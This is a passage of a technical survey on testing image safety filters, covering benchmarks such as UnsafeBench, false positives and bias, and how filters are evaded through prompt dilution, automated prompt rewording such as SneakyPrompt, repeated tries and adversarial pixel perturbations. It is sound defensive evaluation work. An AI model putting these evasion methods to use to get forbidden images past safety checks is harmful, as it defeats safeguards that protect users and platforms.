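Some harm is hard to express as a concept. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers pictures that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as a forged record or a diagram that explains a dangerous procedure, even if nothing in them looks violent or sexual. It contains 500 pictures that human reviewers confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of the same kinds. The five guard models tested on the pictures alone caught between 1.6% and 44.0% of the harmful ones. Google's guard model ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6% of the harmful pictures and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about this kind of harm.

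GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, caught 62.6% when Zhu and colleagues gave it a policy covering all their risk areas. Like most of the detectors tested, it had no false positives. But with only 200 harmless pictures, that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%, or nearly 15,000 wrongly blocked pictures in the example of a million. The study did not test CLIP-based filters. A concept list seems a poor fit for the task, because a genuine invoice and a forged one can have the same subject, layout and style.

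Who decides what counts as harmful also matters. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected generated pictures that participants in the Global South identified as harmful and ran ShieldGemma 2 on them with its three standard categories: violence, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. At a threshold of 0.5, the model classified 55.5% of the pictures as safe. Some of these misses must come from a coverage gap, since participants objected to things outside the three categories. But the pictures they marked as sexually explicit were the hardest for the model to detect, even though it has a category for them. This suggests the participants and the model's developers disagree about what counts as sexually explicit.

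### Harmless pictures that the filter blocks

Attackers can cause false alarms deliberately, but ordinary pictures also cause many. In one case, Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. The checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts, though the pictures were not explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", so the swimsuit alone can't explain the blocks. They found that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "NSFW".

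CLIP learned that concept from captions, which reflect much more than what is visible in the picture. People also put "NSFW" on jokes, insults and political posts. If such posts often showed Trump, training would have moved images of him closer to "NSFW" in CLIP's embedding space. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not released the training data. Whatever the cause, the association came with the encoder, and the checker applies it whenever it compares an image with the concept vector. The checker's builder did not choose the association and probably did not know about it.

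Adjusting the threshold is a poor fix here, because raising the one for "NSFW" until the Trump pictures pass would also admit explicit pictures with similar scores. A classifier head can do better if its training set includes harmless pictures of the people and situations that trigger false positives, but the builder must first identify those people and situations. Rando and colleagues also mention abstract pictures that were close to both the sexual and the special care concepts. Few testers would have thought to try those.

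CLIP's training data also seems to have included some pornography, despite OpenAI's choice of websites. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites as evidence OpenAI's own visualisations of what activates individual units in one CLIP model. The explicit pictures may help a CLIP-based filter recognise nudity, but CLIP may also have learned whatever their captions associated with the people in them.

Classifiers that don't use CLIP have similar problems. *Large image datasets* (2020) applied an older NSFW classifier to the categories of ImageNet and found the highest average scores in categories where most of the people were young women. The bikini category averaged 0.859 on a scale from 0 to 1. Not all of the high scores were mistakes, because the score included a "sexy" class and reviewers found 24 voyeuristic photographs among the bikini pictures. Paintings are a clearer test of wrongful flagging.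 *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) ran three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudes and found that two of them wrongly flagged depictions of women significantly more often than depictions of men. All three wrongly flagged a larger share of art from before the twentieth century than of later art.

An average false positive rate hides such differences. A filter can wrongly block half of the harmless pictures of a particular person while blocking only 2% of harmless pictures overall. An evaluator can generate the same harmless scene with different people in it, as Rando and colleagues did, and compare the rates. Scores can also reveal differences when the filter blocks nothing. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) makes this point about CLIP's labels, where the distribution below the top label can reveal a bias that the top label doesn't. For a concept filter, the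 evaluator can compare how close each group of pictures comes to each threshold, because slightly tightening a threshold later could start blocking one group and not another.

The harmless part of a test set should contain many pictures that are easy to mistake for unsafe ones. *SingGuard* (2026) argues that many benchmarks have too few of these, so a model can score well by blocking too much. Its image collection has 10,697 unsafe pictures and 29,966 harmless but sensitive ones, such as medical and artistic material.

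### How UnsafeBench measured accuracy

UnsafeBench remains the main test that compares several CLIP-based filters. Qu and colleagues measured the filters' accuracy on ordinary pictures as well as testing them on pictures with altered pixels. They took 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. They derived 158 search terms from the category definitions, with help from a language model, then searched LAION-5B for pictures from the web and Lexica, an online gallery, for generated ones.

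The searches produced 12,932 pictures. Two of the researchers labelled each picture as safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third decided when they disagreed. Removing the unusable ones left 10,146 pictures, about 40% of them unsafe. The safe pictures also came from searches for unsafe terms, so they are harder to classify than everyday photographs. A filter's false positive rate on UnsafeBench is therefore probably higher than it would be in normal traffic.

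The labellers' agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47. Kappa compares the observed agreement p<sub>o</sub> with the agreement p<sub>e</sub> that people would reach by handing out the same labels at random:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If the labellers used the three labels about as often as they appear in the final data, the agreement expected by chance, p<sub>e</sub>, is about 0.37. A kappa of 0.47, which statisticians usually call moderate, then means the labellers agreed on roughly two pictures in three. This limits what the benchmark can show, because some of a filter's "errors" are pictures to which one of the researchers gave the same label as the filter.

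Qu and colleagues report F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number between 0 and 1:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

TP is the number of unsafe pictures blocked, FP the number of harmless pictures blocked and FN the number of unsafe pictures missed. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Like precision, F1 depends on the base rate. The filter in the example above, with 90% recall and 2% false positives, has an F1 of 0.46 when 1% of the pictures are unsafe. On a test set with 40% unsafe pictures, the same filter at the same threshold would have an F1 of 0.93.

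F1 also weights misses and false alarms equally. Of the three thresholds in the first table, the high one has the best F1 (0.67), but it misses 2,500 unsafe pictures, while the low one misses only 500. A builder who picks the threshold with the best F1 accepts this equal weighting, even without having considered whether it suits the filter.

The test covered eight classifiers: the four CLIP-based filters from the previous comparisons, NudeNet, and three vision-language models (the open LLaVA and InstructBLIP, and OpenAI's GPT-4V, which is now several generations old). Qu and colleagues scored each classifier only on the categories it was meant to cover, so the table has gaps. The last two columns combine real and generated pictures.

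| Classifier | Sexual, real | Sexual, generated | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
| LAION's detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| Multi-headed classifier | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.426 | 0.292 |
| Q16 | – | – | 0.648 | 0.533 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.550 | 0.210 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.615 | 0.270 |
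| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.738 | 0.423 |

The scoring rule is fair to the developers but can mislead a buyer. The Stable Diffusion checker's overall score for sexual content is 0.785, one of the better results in the study, but this excludes the ten categories the checker doesn't cover.

Within its own category, the checker did better than LAION's trained detector on both real and generated pictures. The comparison used only one threshold for each, so it doesn't prove that the concept list separates safe from unsafe pictures better. But it shows that a list of words with hand-set thresholds can compete with a trained detector when the category is visually distinctive and many words describe it.

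Every classifier detected hateful pictures poorly. Such a picture may consist of a symbol, a caricature or a harmless photograph with a hateful message. Q16 had the highest F1, 0.533, but it missed 30.6% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. A platform that worries mainly about missing hate might still prefer GPT-4V and pay people to review what it flags. Running both classifiers would still have missed 58 hateful pictures, some of which showed well-known neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols.

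### From real to generated pictures

A safety checker judges only generated pictures, so the second column of the table matters most for it. The Stable Diffusion checker's F1 on sexual content was 0.833 on real pictures but 0.727 on generated ones, and LAION's detector and NudeNet also scored lower on generated pictures. On hateful content, all five classifiers did worse on generated pictures, and Q16's F1 dropped from 0.641 to 0.336.

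Qu and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to a distribution shift, meaning that the pictures a classifier judges differ systematically from those it learned from. LAION's detector and NudeNet learned from pictures on the web. The multi-headed classifier, which learned only from generated pictures, improved from 0.692 to 0.815. But LLaVA improved too, without such training, so the match between training and test pictures can't be the only cause. The two sets also came from different sources, and any difference in the share of unsafe pictures within a category would change F1 by itself.

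To find out why pictures were misclassified, the team grouped them by similarity and looked at typical examples. Many of the generated ones showed nudity or violence in the style of a painting or drawing, and many were grids of four or nine small pictures. The team then took real pictures that the classifiers had identified correctly, made increasingly painterly versions and grids with more and more cells, and discarded any whose content had changed. NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16 generally detected less as the style became stronger and the grids finer. Only 17 original pictures and 153 variations remained, which is enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not to estimate its size.

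Low resolution may explain the grid result for the two CLIP-based filters. Their default encoder, ViT-L/14, shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell of a four-by-four grid is only 56 pixels wide. A builder could split a grid into its cells and check each one separately, though this would take more passes through the encoder. Style is harder to deal with, partly because it is also a policy question. Many services allow a painted nude but forbid a photographed one, while UnsafeBench counted both as unsafe if the content fitted the definition. That difference in rules may account for some of the measured decline.

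The table also shows that the multi-headed classifier beat the Stable Diffusion checker on generated sexual pictures, 0.815 to 0.727, although both use the same kind of CLIP embedding. The embedding must therefore contain information that separates these pictures, which the checker's concept vectors and thresholds fail to use. For this category at least, better training data would help sooner than a new encoder.

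In Friedrich and colleagues' data, classifiers also disagreed more about generated pictures than about real photographs. All four accepted 93.9% of 1.5 million real photographs, but about 84% of the generated pictures. Most of the difference came from LlamaGuard 3, which flagged 3.38% of the photographs and 12.76% of the generated pictures. The generated collection may have contained more unsafe material, but the other three classifiers' flag rates rose much less.

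### What newer benchmarks add

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, tested older filters on images from newer generators. Their study compared recent Stable Diffusion models with multimodal language models that can generate images. Two people labelled 400 of the images, with good agreement (kappa 0.786). The Stable Diffusion checker matched their labels on 59.0% of the images, the multi-headed classifier on 73.5% and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2%. The prompts covered sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content, so the checker's low figure reflects both errors and categories it doesn't cover. That figure is still the relevant one for an operator who needs to filter all five categories.

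The UnsafeBench pictures are also used to test guard models. *SingGuard* reports an F1 of 0.842 for GuardReasoner-VL, between 0.778 and 0.800 for its own models, 0.543 for GPT-5.1 and 0.496 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4V had scored 0.717 on a test portion of about the same size. GPT-5.1 probably scored lower because its standard for what is unsafe differs from UnsafeBench's, which includes political pictures and spam. It is unlikely to be worse than GPT-4V at recognising what is in a picture, since it reached 0.868 on weapons and 0.878 on hateful memes in the same comparison. The wording of the request also affects the score. GPT-4V's F1 was 0.61 when Qu and colleagues asked it only whether a picture was safe, and up to 0.71 when they included the definitions.

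The newer results on hate look much better than Q16's 0.533, but they come from hateful memes, a different set of pictures that usually have the message written on them. Progress is also uneven, as LlamaGuard 3's vision model scored 0.650 on the memes but 0.0025 on weapons, missing practically every weapon.

A simple CLIP filter can match the best of these UnsafeBench scores if it is trained on pictures from the same benchmark. Qu and colleagues trained 11 linear heads on CLIP embeddings of 80% of the UnsafeBench pictures, and the heads scored 0.859 on the remaining 20%. Their scores on other collections varied widely, with 0.954 on NudeNet's pornographic pictures, 0.654 on the generated pictures from the multi-headed classifier's training set and 0.365 on the Socio-Moral Image Database. A high score on one benchmark may therefore mean only that a filter has learned that benchmark's pictures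 and rules.

Those rules vary a lot. The test collection in *SafeVision* (2025) has 2,863 pictures (2,213 of them generated) in 15 categories, including alcohol and identity cards. Before comparing a filter's score with anyone else's, an evaluator should match the benchmark's categories to the service's rules, drop those the service allows, and collect new pictures for any rule the benchmark leaves out.

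## Testing the filter against reworded prompts

A safety checker never receives the prompt, so rewording a request can get past it only by changing the picture. Rando and colleagues did this by adding unrelated details to requests for sexual pictures, a method they called prompt dilution. The results often passed the Stable Diffusion checker, even though its concept list covers sexual content, and one prompt got through about half the time. The method requires no knowledge of the concept list. The pictures still broke the rules, because a content policy applies to every part of a picture, but the checker compresses the whole picture into one vector before comparing it with the listed concepts.

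### A toy model of dilution

Suppose a picture has a forbidden part and a harmless part. Let c be the concept vector for the forbidden part and b the vector for the harmless part, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If the forbidden part makes up a share w of the scene, take the picture's embedding to be wc + (1−w)b. Its dot product with c is w, because b contributes nothing, and by Pythagoras its length is the square root of w² + (1−w)². Dividing one by the other gives the cosine similarity:

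$$\text{score}=\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}$$

With a threshold of 0.6, the filter gives these verdicts:

| Forbidden share of the scene | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.97 | block |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | block |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | pass |

The verdict changes at a share of about 0.43. In the toy model, the builder could fix this by lowering the threshold to 0.2 without flagging harmless pictures, because a picture with no forbidden content scores exactly 0. Real harmless pictures score well above 0, so lowering the threshold would flag some of them.

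A single dominant subject also hides the forbidden part better than several unrelated ones do. For a forbidden share of 0.2, the score is 0.24 when one subject makes up the other 80% of the scene, and 0.45 when four unrelated things split it equally. Because the four vectors are at right angles to each other, they pull the embedding less strongly in any one direction than a single vector would.

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) give some theoretical support for adding the vectors. They find that if the embedding of a picture of two objects should be close to both objects and far from everything else, the ideal embedding is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled back to length 1. Extending this to k equally prominent objects whose vectors are at right angles gives each object a score of 1/√k, which is 0.50 for four objects and 0.35 for eight.

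Kang and colleagues also measured the effect on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The more labelled objects a photograph contained, the lower its average similarity to each label. Beyond six to eight objects, the photographs were about as close to the labels as pictures of random noise. A threshold low enough to catch one object in such a scene would also catch a lot of noise.

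### How real CLIP scores differ from the toy

Real scores occupy a much narrower range, which is why the Stable Diffusion checker's thresholds are low. A picture that would score 0.25 if it showed only the forbidden content has to lose only 0.06 to get down to a threshold of 0.19 and be allowed. Real concepts are also not at right angles to each other in CLIP's embedding space. A bedroom or a beach may raise the score for nudity, while an unrelated street scene may not, so the filter can block one picture and allow another with the same share of forbidden content.

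The share w has no exact counterpart in a real picture, but an object's weight in the embedding depends partly on its size. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) made computer-generated scenes with one large object and three small ones, then looked for the single-object picture with the closest embedding. With OpenAI's CLIP, the closest picture showed the large object 65% of the time and each of the small ones 9% to 17% of the time. The imbalance was smaller in real photographs, where the largest object was the match 43% of the time. The encoder divides a picture into small squares, and Abbasi and colleagues found that large objects, which cover more squares, get more weight in the embedding.

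A search test shows the same effect at smaller sizes. In *DetailCLIP*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) used CLIP to search for photographs by the name of an object in them. The correct result came first in 8.6% of searches when objects could be any size, and in 4.0% when no object covered more than 1% of its picture.

CLIP's accuracy also depends on where an object is in the image. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave CLIP photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture and four descriptions to choose from. ViT-L/14, the encoder in most of the filters described so far, chose correctly 94.2% of the time when the object was near the centre and 76.7% when it was not. The smaller ViT-B/32 dropped from 62.9% to 31.9%. Object size and surroundings also varied between these photographs, so the team pasted objects of fixed size onto plain textures,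 and the gap remained in the models they tested. The encoder's internal vectors for individual squares of the image still contained information about objects near the edge, but that information disappeared when the encoder combined the vectors into one.

Some filters lose the edges of a picture even earlier, during preprocessing. CLIP's standard preprocessing scales the picture's shorter side to the input size and crops to the central square, which discards 44% of a 16:9 picture. A builder should check for this before testing any prompts, and can fix it by padding the picture or running the filter on overlapping squares.

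Other objects in a picture can also weaken CLIP's response to an object. According to *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), CLIP responds only weakly to "person" when a plane, motorcycle or bus dominates the photograph. It encodes the dominant object together with its surroundings and hardly separates the two. This is a particular problem for nudity filters, which depend on detecting people.

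An image embedding may still contain the relevant information when its similarity score is low. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes linear classifiers that identify the attributes of particular objects from CLIP's image embeddings. Their accuracy was about 0.9 with two objects and about 0.6 with many, both well above chance. A classifier head trained on diluted examples may therefore catch pictures that a concept list misses. However, the scenes were simple and computer-generated, so accuracy may not be the same on a crowded photograph.

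### Checking regions separately

The obvious fix, which Rando and colleagues suggested, is to cut the picture into regions and check each one. In the toy model, a forbidden part with a share of 0.2 in the whole picture might have a share of 0.8 in one region, which would raise its score from 0.24 to 0.97.

But each crop is another chance for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless crops and checks n of them independently, the share of harmless pictures it blocks is

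$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If each of nine crops has a 1% false alarm rate and their errors are independent, the filter wrongly blocks about 8.6% of harmless pictures. In the earlier example of a service with 990,000 harmless pictures, the number wrongly blocked would rise from 9,900 to about 85,600. Crops of the same picture resemble each other, so their errors are not independent and the true rate will be lower. It could be as low as 1% if the false alarms all come from the same few pictures, and it cannot exceed 9%. To get back to 1% under independence, the builder would have to raise the threshold until only 0.11% of harmless crops triggered it, which would lose some of the recall the crops were meant to add.

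The 1% may also be too optimistic. A builder who measured it on whole pictures should measure it again on crops, because a close-up of an elbow or a shoulder lacks the context that shows it is harmless. The filter should still check the whole picture too, because some violations also depend on context. For example, a hateful message may depend on both a caption at the top and a face at the bottom.

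A grid of nine crops can also cut an object in half. Zhang, Shen and colleagues worked out a set of overlapping squares of different sizes that covers every object above a chosen size. If the smallest squares are a tenth of the picture's side, their formula gives roughly 160 crops, each of which needs its own pass through the encoder. If each crop of a harmless picture had a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the errors were independent, the filter would block about 80% of harmless pictures. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained a small model to merge the crops' embeddings into one more detailed vector, which avoids a separate decision for each crop but still requires encoding every crop.

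Other repairs use a single pass. Kang and colleagues kept the vectors for all the squares, compared each with every word of the text, and trained a small network to score the resulting grid of similarities. Accuracy on a test of objects' relative positions rose from 30.5% to 63.7%. The same method lowered accuracy at naming flowers from 67.7% to 43.7%, so a builder who tries it should also test it on pictures that the old filter handled well. Chew and colleagues tried drawing red boxes around detected objects to attract the encoder's attention. This raised one model's accuracy on off-centre objects by 40 points but did not improve it for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, whose accuracy on central objects fell to 87.6%. None of these studies tested a safety filter.

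Crops are probably worth using for categories where a miss is very serious, or as a second check on images that score near a threshold. For everything else, a detector that finds body parts or weapons directly may give fewer false alarms than checking a grid of crops with CLIP.

### What automated search found in 2023

Dilution by hand is slow and unreliable. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, automated the search for prompts that pass a filter. Their program repeatedly changed a blocked prompt, submitted it and used the result to choose the next change. It was looking for prompts that passed and still produced a picture matching the original request. The team started from 200 prompts written with ChatGPT for most of the tests, and ran them against Stable Diffusion with six different filters and against OpenAI's DALL·E 2. The success rates are percentages:

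| Filter | What it checks | Success in the search | Success on re-use | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | picture | 100 | 69.4 | 9.5 |
| LAION's detector | picture | 100 | 69.7 | 22.3 |
| NSFW classifier without CLIP | picture | 100 | 71.5 | 17.2 |
| Classifier that blocks cats and dogs | picture | 99.4 | 59.3 | 17.3 |
| Word list | prompt | 100 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Text classifier | prompt | 78.8 | 100 | 19.7 |
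| DALL·E 2's own filter | undisclosed | 57.2 | 100 | 24.5 |

For comparison, the example prompts from Rando and colleagues got past the Stable Diffusion checker 33.3% of the time on one try each and 23.5% over repeated tries, though there were very few prompts. None got past DALL·E 2's filter.

These results are for old generators, and the search used CLIP similarity to decide whether a picture still matched the request, which is a weak test of whether the picture breaks a policy. Yang and colleagues also concluded that larger filters resist evasion better, but the evidence is weak because the text classifier, by far the largest of the six filters, differed from the others in much more than size.

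MIT Technology Review's *Text-to-image AI models can be tricked into generating disturbing images* (2023) reported that the prompts no longer worked on DALL·E 2 by November, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 remained vulnerable. OpenAI was able to respond centrally, but anyone who had already downloaded the open model could keep using the version the researchers had tested. An attacker may not even need a search program. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that plain language alone succeeded in 49% to 74% of attempts on four image services.

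### Prompt filters, image filters and a shared encoder

The re-use column in the table shows a difference between filters that check prompts and filters that check pictures. A prompt filter returns the same result for the same text every time, so a wording that passes once keeps passing until someone updates the filter, and people can share it. An image filter checks a new picture each time, because the generator starts from random noise. A prompt that got past one of the image filters during the search did so again only 59% to 72% of the time. DALL·E 2's re-use rate of 100% is consistent with a filter that acted mainly on the prompt, although OpenAI had not disclosed how its filter worked.

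A reworded prompt evades a filter if it passes the filter and still makes the generator produce the forbidden image. This is possible when the filter and the generator process text differently. A word list matches spellings, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates images from the vectors that CLIP's text encoder produces. A text with none of the listed words can still produce vectors close to those of a forbidden request. An attacker can search for such texts with a downloaded copy of the encoder, without querying the service.

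In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues built a prompt filter on top of the generator's own text encoder, so it checks the vectors the generator uses to make the image. An operator gives the filter a list of forbidden concepts and can change the list without retraining. The table shows the filter's accuracy on listed concepts that were not in its training data. Half the prompts were harmless, so guessing would score 50%.

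| Prompt filter | Concept named | Synonym used | Text optimised against the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| CLIP text similarity, no training | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| General language model | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The second row shows that sharing an encoder isn't enough. The untrained filter compares one vector for the whole prompt with one vector for the concept, so the other words in the prompt dilute the score, just as other objects dilute a picture's. Latent Guard learns to give more weight to the words related to each concept. The language model did better on the optimised texts, but it has 7 billion parameters and took 0.38 seconds per prompt, compared with about a millisecond for Latent Guard. The optimised texts targeted CLIP's encoder, not Latent Guard, so an attacker who knew about the filter might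 do better.

Hiding which version of CLIP the generator uses would not have helped much against the 2023 search. Yang and colleagues ran the search with a copy of the generator's text encoder and with a different encoder. It always succeeded, needing an average of 9.6 queries with the copy and 9.5 with the other encoder. The only benefit of the copy was that the pictures were somewhat closer to the original request. The experiment did not change the safety checker, so it does not show whether a checker with an unrelated encoder would have caught more. It suggests that an operator should test as though the attacker has a good substitute for the generator's encoder.

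Using a generator and a checker from the same family also creates a risk that a picture will satisfy both for the same reason. The generator is designed to produce a picture that fits the prompt's CLIP vectors, and if CLIP puts an innocent-sounding description close to a forbidden scene, the checker has the same association. The operator has to measure whether separate filters tend to miss the same pictures.

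### Why persistence pays

Randomness in the generator means that a failed attempt costs an attacker little, since the next one produces a different picture. If each try has a probability p of passing and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1−(1−p)<sup>n</sup>:

| Chance per try | 4 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 4% | 18% | 63% |
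| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |

A filter that stops 95% of attempts fails against most people who try 20 times. The Stable Diffusion checker's suggestion to try another random seed is reasonable after a false alarm, but a hosted service should not give everyone that advice.

Real attempts are less independent than this. Mustafa and colleagues report results for several attacks on Stable Diffusion with one picture per prompt and with four. SneakyPrompt's success rate, averaged over three filters, rose from 20.2% with one picture to 37.9% with four. Independent attempts with the same chance of success for every prompt would have given about 59%. The gap is probably because some prompts nearly always pass and others almost never do, so repeating the latter gains little. The study used the safety checkers themselves to judge success, so the success rates are less reliable than the comparison between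 them. An evaluator should generate many pictures per prompt and record each prompt's success rate separately, because an average doesn't show which prompts work nearly every time.

A rate limit reduces the number of tries an attacker gets, but it helps only if it is low. If each try has a 5% chance of success, an attacker allowed five tries a day has a 23% chance of succeeding on the first day and an 83% chance within a week. The search by Yang and colleagues needed fewer than 25 queries on average against every filter they tested, so a limit of several hundred pictures a day would not have stopped it. That limit would have slowed a brute-force search, which took 1,094 queries on average.

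A service can use blocked attempts to identify and suspend attackers' accounts. If each try has a 5% chance of passing the filter, an attacker is blocked 19 times on average before the first success. If the service suspends an account after five blocks, the attacker has a 23% chance of succeeding before the suspension, compared with 64% for someone who can make 20 tries. An ordinary user whose harmless pictures each have a 2% chance of being wrongly blocked would reach five blocks in 20 pictures about once in 26,000 cases.

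That last figure holds only if false alarms occur at random, and they don't. Someone who works with medical pictures, or who wants several versions of a harmless scene that the filter wrongly blocks, could reach five blocks in a few minutes. A person should review such accounts before the service closes them. Attackers can also open new accounts, so the service needs a way to link them, for example by payment details or very similar prompts.

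Monitoring works best when the filter is already good, because a prompt that passes every time leaves no blocks to count. The service can find such a prompt only by checking a sample of the pictures that passed. This is also the only way to find forbidden content that got through without anyone trying to evade the filter.

### Building the prompt test set

Liu and colleagues' test collection is a useful model for defenders. They began with 723 harmful concepts and had a language model write prompts containing each one. They then made versions that replaced the concept with a synonym or with text optimised against the encoder. For each forbidden prompt, the language model also wrote a harmless one that removed the concept but kept the rest of the sentence. A filter that blocks both prompts in a pair is reacting to the setting or the subject, not the forbidden concept. Liu and colleagues kept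 145 of the concepts out of training to test the filter on concepts it had not learned.

As with picture benchmarks, the concepts should match the service's own policy. Latent Guard's accuracy on an outside collection of prompts fell from 79.4% with its full concept list to 60.0% with half the list, and recognising synonyms did not make up for the missing concepts.

To test for dilution, the evaluator can write several versions of each request, in which the forbidden element is the whole subject, half the scene, or a small detail near the centre or the edge. The results form a curve that shows where the filter begins to fail. The evaluator should also vary the word order, because Abbasi and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder gives more weight to objects mentioned early in a sentence, and that word order changes how prominent the objects are in generated pictures.

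Testers can measure much of this without producing anything harmful. Yang and colleagues demonstrated their method on a filter that blocked cats and dogs. A builder can likewise add a harmless concept to the list, set its threshold in the same way as the others, and see how small the object has to be before the filter misses it. This is especially useful for categories where even test pictures would be illegal. The test measures the weakness of the design, but not how well the filter recognises the real category.

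The test should record the verdict at each stage. If the prompt filter blocks a request, the evaluator should still generate the picture in a closed test system, where the law allows it, and run the safety checker on it. Otherwise a strong prompt filter can hide the fact that the safety checker catches almost nothing, until a new wording gets past the first stage. People should then check the pictures that passed, because a reworded prompt often produces a harmless picture that should be allowed.

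The operator should repeat the test whenever the generator, encoder, thresholds or concept list changes. A new generator can turn the same words into a different picture, so an unchanged filter may start to fail. If the generator has not changed, the operator can use the same prompts and random seeds before and after the update and compare the verdicts one by one. Comparing overall failure rates is less sensitive, since with 1,000 separate prompts in each test, a rise from 5% to 6% could easily be chance.

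Part of the set should stay fixed for these comparisons, and part should be new each time. Blocking last year's prompts is easy and is little evidence that the filter will catch the next rewording, so the team that tunes the filter should not see the new prompts in advance. Every run should also include the harmless prompt from each pair, because an update may stop all the reworded requests by blocking everything that resembles them.

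## Testing the filter against altered pixels

Altering the pixels of an uploaded picture can change a filter's verdict without changing what a person sees. This matters most for services that host or edit users' pictures. It is less of a threat to a safety checker that inspects pictures generated on its own server, because the user can't alter the pixels between generation and the check. Users can't control those pixels exactly through the prompt either, because, as *SC-Pro* (2025) points out, users of a real service can't control the generator's random noise.

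An operator whose service accepts only text can focus most of its testing on prompts. An editing service needs to test both prompts and altered images. An altered upload can affect the check on the upload and the check on the finished picture, which the generator makes partly from the upload.

### A search within a fixed budget

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size ViT-L/14 takes, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. Scale each number to lie between 0 and 1. An adversarial perturbation adds a small amount δ<sub>i</sub> to each number x<sub>i</sub>, and the perturbation budget ε limits the size of every one of these amounts. Finding the most damaging perturbation is then an optimisation problem:

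$$\max_{\delta}\;L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every } i$$

Here y is the correct verdict and L is the loss, which grows as the filter's output moves away from y. Qu and colleagues tested the UnsafeBench classifiers this way with ε = 0.01. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so each value can change by at most about two and a half levels, which is very hard to see.

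To get an unsafe picture past the Stable Diffusion checker, the perturbation has to lower every positive margin among the 17 to zero or below. To make the checker block a harmless picture, it only has to raise one margin above zero, and the search can target whichever is easiest to raise. An attacker might want this, for example, to get other people's accounts suspended for reposting an innocent-looking picture.

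### Why so many pixel values help the attacker

The gradient g<sub>i</sub> measures how fast the filter's score changes as pixel value i changes. For small perturbations, the individual effects simply add up:

$$\Delta s\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\,\delta_i\;\le\;\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_i|$$

The right-hand side is the largest change in score that the budget allows, reached when every pixel value moves in the direction that lowers the score. Suppose the gradients have an average size of 0.00001, so that each value has little effect on its own. Changing all 150,528 values by 0.01 in the right directions lowers the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.00001, or about 0.015. That would take a picture's score from 0.200 to 0.185, below a threshold of 0.19.

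If changes of the same size go up or down at random, their contributions mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.01 × 0.00001 × √150,528, or 0.00004. The deliberate perturbation is about 388 times as effective, even though it changes each pixel value by the same amount. A test with random noise therefore provides almost no evidence about deliberate perturbations.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that even a linear model is vulnerable to tiny changes in its inputs if it has enough of them. At the time, many researchers blamed this vulnerability on the irregularity of neural networks. Using a simpler classifier head in a CLIP-based filter doesn't fix the problem, because the encoder has already turned many tiny pixel changes into one large change in the embedding that the head receives.

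Experiments support the view that higher dimension makes classifiers easier to fool. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) limited the search to a few directions in the space of possible pictures, and perturbations became hard to find even with large budgets. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same high-resolution pictures to a range of sizes. Larger pictures needed less distortion, on average, to change the classification. This held for several kinds of network, including some that their developers had made more robust.

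The effect probably grows more slowly than the simple sum suggests, because each pixel value tends to matter less when there are more pixels. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the vulnerability of common networks before training grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Going from 224 to 336 pixels per side gives 2.25 times as many inputs, which would multiply the vulnerability by 1.5. A builder who raises the resolution to catch small objects should repeat the pixel tests, because the change could also make the filter easier to fool with altered pixels.

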